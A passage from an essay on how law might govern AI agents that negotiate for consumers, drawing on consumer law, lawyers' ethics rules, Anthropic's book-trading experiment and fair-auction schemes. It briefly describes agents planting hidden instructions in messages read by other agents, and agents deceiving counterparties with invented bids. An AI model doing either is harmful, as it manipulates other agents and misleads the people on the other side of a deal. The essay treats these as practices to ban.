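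General consumer law may cover some tricks. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against statements that would mislead a reasonable consumer. An invented review fits that description whether a person or an agent reads it. A hidden instruction is a less clear case, because only the agent reads it.

Protections for shoppers may not help if sellers won't deal with their agents. Kern (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, gives the example of a car dealer who decides which prices to disclose, through which channels and on what conditions. If the dealer shuts out a buyer's agent, the buyer can remain at a disadvantage however good the agent is. The article centers on an interview with the head of CarEdge, which sells negotiating agents to car buyers and would benefit if agents had a right of access to sellers. Dealers could object that some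 agents send floods of requests or try to trick the dealers' own software.

### What an agent owes each side

In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had been consulting law firms about how an agent should negotiate for someone (summarized in Swedish in Colliander 2026, *AI ska förhandla din lön*). According to people with knowledge of the talks, the company wanted to learn how lawyers press a client's case while keeping the outcome reasonable. One idea was for the user to sign a document, much like a power of attorney, setting out the agent's task and rules. Anthropic was also weighing how often an agent should check with its user, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". The company declined to comment to the newspaper.

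Lawyers' own rules suggest how a market might separate acceptable bargaining from deception. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid a lawyer to knowingly lie to the other side about an important fact, but they don't usually count a statement about the lowest price a client will accept as a statement of fact. By that standard, a seller's agent could say that it won't go below 90 when its limit is 60, but it probably couldn't invent a rival bidder, and it certainly couldn't plant an instruction in its message. Such a rule would still allow agents to bargain better than others while banning one of the clearest forms of predation.

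Project Swap, in which 201 Anthropic employees traded books through AI agents, suggests that a considerate agent can do almost as well for its owner as a ruthless one. Half the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the others tried to make sure that everyone, not only their owner, got a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing Haiku with Opus raised the score six times as much. The MIT-led negotiation contest found that warm agents generally did better than cold ones.

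Both sides can gain from trading books, because people like different ones. When two agents haggle over the price of a machine part, whatever one gives up goes to the other, so a kind agent could lose much more than it would trading books.

Anthropic's report on Project Swap compares agents with human professionals. An American stockbroker has to seek the best available price for a client, and brokers and advisers have to pass licensing exams. The report suggests that AI agents may need something similar, plus a test of whether they have understood the people they represent. A one-time exam would be of limited use for an old agent, though, because its opponents keep improving after the test. A yearly test against current models would be more useful but would cost more.

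American law has recognized deals between electronic agents for more than 20 years. Anthropic's statement after Project Deal that the legal frameworks for such deals did not yet exist is therefore too strong for contracts, as is the argument in *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* that these markets are closer than lawyers are ready for. Both claims fit better when the harm comes from many agents at once. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to control their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. Baronchelli would divide the powers among several institutions, as financial markets do, and asks whether a person harmed by the agents' combined actions could reach anyone with the authority to fix the problem.

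### Equal budgets and shared agents

All of these protections leave people with agents of different quality. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving each person the same amount of a special currency, which their agent would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power, private data or a place at the front of a queue. They adapt the idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who used an imaginary auction to explain fair shares.

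Suppose two people get 100 credits each. One values a night of extra computing at 70 credits and access to a property database at 30. The other values the computing at 40 and the database at 60. If both bid what the items are worth to them, the first gets the computing and has 30 credits left, while the second gets the database and has 40 left. Neither would trade their item and remaining credits for the other's, which is Dworkin's test of a fair result.

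Equal budgets don't remove the advantage of a better agent. If the first person's agent predicts the rival bid of 40, it can win the computing with a bid of 41 and keep 29 more credits for the next auction. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may bid better or get more out of what they win. Their scheme also requires everyone to take part, so people without agents would need some other protection. It covers only resources that someone decides to share out this way, so a landlord and a tenant would still bargain over rent in ordinary money.

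A government or a consumer group could instead run one good agent for anyone who wants it. The operator could test each new model and compare prices over thousands of deals, which a household can't do. But a landlord's agent that learned to exploit the shared agent could use the same trick on every tenant who relies on it. The operator would need to watch for such exploits and fix the weaknesses quickly, and users would have to trust it with their price limits.

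### The case against protection

Losses give owners a reason to replace bad agents. Suppose an old agent loses 5 on each deal, and a replacement would cost 3 and find new value of 4 that the two sides share equally. Without protection, the owner gains 7 by upgrading and pays 3. If a rule cuts the loss from 5 to 0.5, the owner would gain only 2.5 by upgrading, so the owner keeps the old agent. The two sides together then save 3 but miss out on 4 of new value. If the replacement would find no new value, however, the same rule prevents an upgrade that would only have moved money from one side to the other.

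Exploitation can also improve the market for everyone else, as the majority noted in the Timber Hill case. If the program had been protected, it might have gone on misleading other traders. Protection also has running costs, such as yearly tests and certificates, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. Rules meant to help weak agents could therefore leave the market to the firms that own strong agents.

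The argument is weakest where owners don't notice their losses and so feel no pressure to upgrade. It also applies more to some protections than to others. A ban on planted instructions still lets a better agent win by offering a lower price, finding a better match or waiting longer. A rule that made every agent accept an even split would also remove the rewards for doing those things.
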